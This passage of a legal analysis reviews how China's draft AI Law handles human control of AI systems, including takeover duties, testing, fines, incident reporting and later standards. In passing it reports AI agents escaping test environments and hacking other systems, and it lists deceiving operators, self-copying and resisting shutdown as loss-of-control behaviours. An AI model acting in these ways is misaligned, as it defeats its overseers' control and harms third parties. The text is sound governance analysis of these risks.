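Version 1.0 deals with both, but its rules for companies are much more precise on content and rights than on keeping control of a model. Article 4, its broadest statement on control, requires everyone who develops, provides or uses AI to ensure that humans can "continuously supervise and control" it, in DigiChina's translation. The Chinese word for "continuously", 始终, is closer to "always" or "from beginning to end", so the principle covers a model long before anyone sells it. Article 2 also applies the law to research and development. But Article 4 doesn't specify what a company must do, and the more practical provisions are scattered across the draft.

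| Article | Who has to act | What it requires or allows | Fine under Article 61? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Developers, providers, users | Keep AI under human supervision and control | No |
| 33 | Developers, providers | Test AI before use or sale, and keep it running safely and as intended | No |
| 34 | Developers, providers | Monitor risks, fix defects and respond to incidents | Yes |
| 50(4) | Providers on the negative list | Ensure that people can intervene or take over at any time | Yes |
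| 51 | National AI authority | Set up risk warnings and an emergency response system | Not aimed at companies |
| 52 | Developers and providers whose work may affect national security | Pass a security review | No |
| 54 | National and local AI authorities | May summon a company over significant risks; the national authority may order a suspension | No |

Article 50(4), the takeover duty, is the most concrete of these. The English version applies it to the "automated operation" of AI, but the Chinese phrase, 自主运行, means "autonomous operation" and shares a word with the draft's definition of AI. So the drafters had in mind systems that act on their own.

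But the duty binds only providers on the negative list. Article 42 gives listed developers extra duties on technical documentation, quality management and safety evaluations, but not on takeover. A laboratory could run a listed model autonomously on its own computers for months without owing this duty. To get its permit, it would have to employ people who know how to supervise AI, but no article expressly requires those people to be able to stop the model.

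Article 33 is broader. It requires developers and providers to ensure that AI runs safely and stably throughout its life cycle and serves its intended purpose. A model that pursued a goal of its own would breach this requirement, so it is the closest thing in version 1.0 to an alignment requirement. But it would also cover a navigation app that keeps crashing, and the article doesn't specify what the test before release must look for. The English version limits the test to security risks "associated with network data", but the Chinese runs its nouns together without punctuation and could equally mean both risks to network data and risks from AI.

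Breaches of Article 33, the testing duty, probably carry no fine because the drafters miscounted by one. Article 61 penalizes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, but the chapter on companies' duties runs from Article 33 to Article 50. Article 61 therefore omits the testing duty and includes Article 51, which binds only the regulator.

Articles 52 and 54 could stop a dangerous project during development. The drafters took Article 52 almost word for word from Article 24 of the Data Security Law, including the rule that the result of a security review is final. They leave the procedure to other regulations. Under Article 54, the authority may order a suspension if it believes that an activity may cause harm, even without a violation. But version 1.0 sets no fine of its own for a company that ignores the order, and the authority can only use the power once it knows about the risk.

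### How precise the draft is about content and rights

Article 14 bans about a dozen kinds of output, from calls to overthrow the socialist system to pornography and false information. It also forbids using AI to infringe a person's privacy, reputation or likeness. Much of the content list repeats Article 4 of China's binding rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, the month the drafters published version 1.0.

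The articles on transparency and fairness are also fairly detailed. Under Article 35, providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, label synthetic content, and explain the system's purpose and basic workings. Article 36 lets users demand an explanation when a system greatly affects individuals' rights, and complain if the answer is unreasonable. Article 37 requires developers to prevent harmful bias at each stage, from labelling data to testing the model.

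These articles identify the harm precisely but are often vague about the remedy. Article 37 requires only "necessary measures" against bias and sets no test of whether they worked, though a developer who reads it still knows what to look for. Version 1.0 has no comparable list of loss-of-control behaviours, such as a system deceiving its operators, copying itself without permission or resisting shutdown.

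The 2023 draft's focus on content and data is understandable, because Chinese law already had detailed rules on both that the drafters could adapt, but nothing similar on models that evade control. They also drew on existing law for Article 66, on civil liability, which resembles Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law. Under Article 66, if AI infringes personal rights and causes damage, a developer or provider that failed in its duties must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

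Requiring the company to prove that it was not at fault makes it easier for a victim to sue. The rule gives less protection against a catastrophe, because no company can pay for damage many times larger than its assets. A developer that met every duty in the law would also have a good defence, even if those duties never required it to check for the behaviour that caused the harm.

### Three cases

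Suppose first that a chatbot writes an appeal to overthrow the socialist system. Article 14 forbids generating such text, whether or not anyone acts on it, and binds the developer, the provider and the user. Article 61 doesn't cover Article 14, but the authority could fine the provider under Article 47, which requires internal systems that keep its AI within the law. Article 46 also requires providers to audit their models' inputs and outputs at least every two years. The existing rules on generative AI would also apply, so a provider has strong reason to make sure before launch that its model won't produce such text.

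If criminals steal a model's weights and use them in a cyberattack, several of the draft's articles still apply. Article 47 requires providers to protect their systems against attacks. Article 34 requires developers to act at once when an incident occurs and to notify providers, who must inform users and report to the authority how it happened and what they have done in response. People whose personal rights are harmed in the attack could sue under Article 66 if the company had neglected its duties. Article 68 confirms that criminal law would apply to the thieves.

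None of this retrieves the stolen copy. Article 34 can require a developer to take down a faulty product until the problem is solved, but this stops only the official version. An emergency response under Article 51 would be more useful, because the authority could warn likely targets. But the authority would need to hear of the theft early, and Article 34 doesn't require developers to report to it. If the thieves robbed a pure research laboratory, the authority might first learn of the theft from the attack.

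The draft is weakest when a model under internal testing gets out of its test environment. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had done this and hacked other systems (Reuters, December 2026). Version 1.0 does require developers to manage risks during testing (Article 38) and to respond immediately to an incident (Article 34), and breaching either article can lead to a fine. But the takeover duty doesn't apply, because nobody is providing the model yet, and the developer has no provider to notify.

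A company that already sells other models counts as a provider, so it arguably has to report the escape to the authority. But it could plausibly reply that the duty covers only products with users, since the report must include steps that users can take to limit the damage, which suggests that the drafters had such products in mind. A laboratory with nothing on the market isn't a provider, so it wouldn't have to report at all. The authority could still order a suspension under Article 54 if it heard about the escape from a victim or an employee. Requiring developers to report serious incidents directly would close most of this gap, and it would take only a few words in Article 34.

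### Two readings of version 1.0

Jason Zhou of Concordia AI told the DigiChina forum that Articles 25 and 50 call for human control through oversight and technical means, including when AI operates autonomously. He saw some convergence with foreign experts, based on these articles and Article 43. He also listed socialist core values, privacy, discrimination, transparency and data security among the draft's major concerns, so he was not claiming that frontier risk dominates it.

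He describes the articles accurately, but his inference from them is weaker. The Chinese wording of Article 50 supports him more strongly than the English does. However, engineers wanted people to be able to take over from industrial robots and self-driving cars long before frontier models became a concern. Chinese officials were also using the language of control before ChatGPT. According to Legal Daily, a national expert committee's ethics norms of September 2021 included "controllable and trustworthy" AI among six basic requirements. The drafters could have written Articles 4 and 50 from that tradition alone, without considering models that resist their operators. Concordia AI's separate work on Chinese experts' statements about frontier risk is more direct evidence of convergence than these articles are.

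Johanna Costigan, writing in the same DigiChina forum, preferred the draft's "immediacy" to the 2023 open letters. She argued that the letters treated AI like a distant meteor instead of a product that companies were already selling, and that they distracted from known problems. She also praised the draft's emphasis on transparency, which she expected to give the Chinese authorities, though perhaps not the public, a clearer view of AI development.

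Costigan's account fits more of the text. Articles 14, 35 to 37 and 66 all address harms that were familiar in 2023, and do so more explicitly than any article addresses loss of control. However, she was too optimistic about transparency to the state. Permits and filings would give the authority a lot of information about products, but Article 34 lets a pure developer keep a serious incident to itself.

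Her contrast between present and speculative harm is also out of date. AI agents already escape from tests and hack other companies, so anyone who wants the law to address immediate harms should want it to cover these too. This doesn't weaken her case for rules on bias and privacy, which compete with incident reporting for little except legislators' attention.

### Control in versions 2.0 and 3.0

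In the 2024 *人工智能法* symposium, Zhou Hui lists "human autonomy" (人类自主) among the general principles of version 2.0. This may well be the successor to Article 4, although the phrase could also mean protecting people's freedom to make their own choices. He says high-risk AI and foundation models need special rules, but the new risks he names are to network security, data security and personal information, along with a challenge to the existing ethical and regulatory order. He doesn't mention loss of control or catastrophic harm.

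Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University, who also contributed to the symposium, wrote that risks had stabilized and fallen into known types even after stronger systems such as Sora and Claude appeared. They thought the technology's effects had not gone far beyond what legislators had imagined. On that view, a law can safely concentrate on known harms.

Zhou and colleagues describe a mechanism in version 3.0 for checking whether new and existing rules still suit the "safety/security landscape posed by AI". This could eventually bring loss of control into the law, if the people doing the checking consider it part of that landscape. MLex reported that the proposal also covers the risks of using AI in medicine and finance. The closest wording to catastrophic harm that commentators have reported is the whistleblower article's reference to potential major harms. The drafters' published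 summary doesn't mention loss of control, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so it is weak evidence of what the full bill contains.

Legal Daily's article on the release did list autonomous decision-making among AI's ethical problems, along with unclear responsibility. It also quoted Fan Mingzhi, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, who urged people to get over their "kitchen knife fear". He argued that bad people can misuse a knife, but most people use it to make life better. The comparison covers misuse but not loss of control, because a knife can't act on its own.

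### What official texts have added since

On 15 September 2025, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. China Daily reports that its preface describes recent breakthroughs as "beyond expectation", citing powerful reasoning models and small open-source models that make AI easier to deploy. Zhao and Zhou Ruijue had written almost the opposite sixteen months earlier. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the new version classifies risks more finely than the 2024 version and introduces principles for grading them.

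One of the framework's principles is to prevent loss of control, but the framework is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a "standards roadmap" that shows growing concern about loss of control.

Standards based on it could have more force. Wang and colleagues explain that mandatory standards are legally binding in China, while a company that follows a recommended standard may benefit from a presumption that it complied with the law. Article 62 of version 1.0 would add another incentive by requiring the authority to consider whether a company followed AI and security standards when setting a fine. A good standard for testing whether people can keep control of a model could therefore matter even if the statute never mentioned loss of control.

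The amended Cybersecurity Law, by contrast, is a binding statute with little specific content on AI. The Standing Committee passed it on 28 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Much of its AI article promotes the industry by supporting training data and computing power, according to China Daily's *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (2025). The article doesn't mention loss of control, and a developer can't easily breach it because it covers what the state will do.

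The ethics review measures of April 2026 come closest to a binding rule on autonomous AI. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* reports that the measures list highly autonomous decision-making among the high-risk science and technology activities that outside experts must review. AI that can mobilise public opinion is on the same list, so here too officials treat control and content together. Companies must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm with the regulator.

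High autonomy is different from loss of control. A system that approves loans without human help may be easy to switch off, while a chatbot that deceives its testers may have little formal power to make decisions. The list is still useful, because an unsupervised system has more opportunity to do damage before anyone notices. The review's value will depend on whether the experts can examine the model itself or only the developer's plans.

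These measures would also strengthen version 1.0 if a legislature adopted it today. Article 40 requires developers and providers to carry out ethics reviews under "relevant national regulations", and a breach can lead to a fine. The 2026 measures would supply much of the detail the drafters left out, including outside review of highly autonomous systems. But an ethics review examines a project in advance. If a model later escaped from a test, a developer that is not also a provider would still have no duty under Article 34 to tell the authority.
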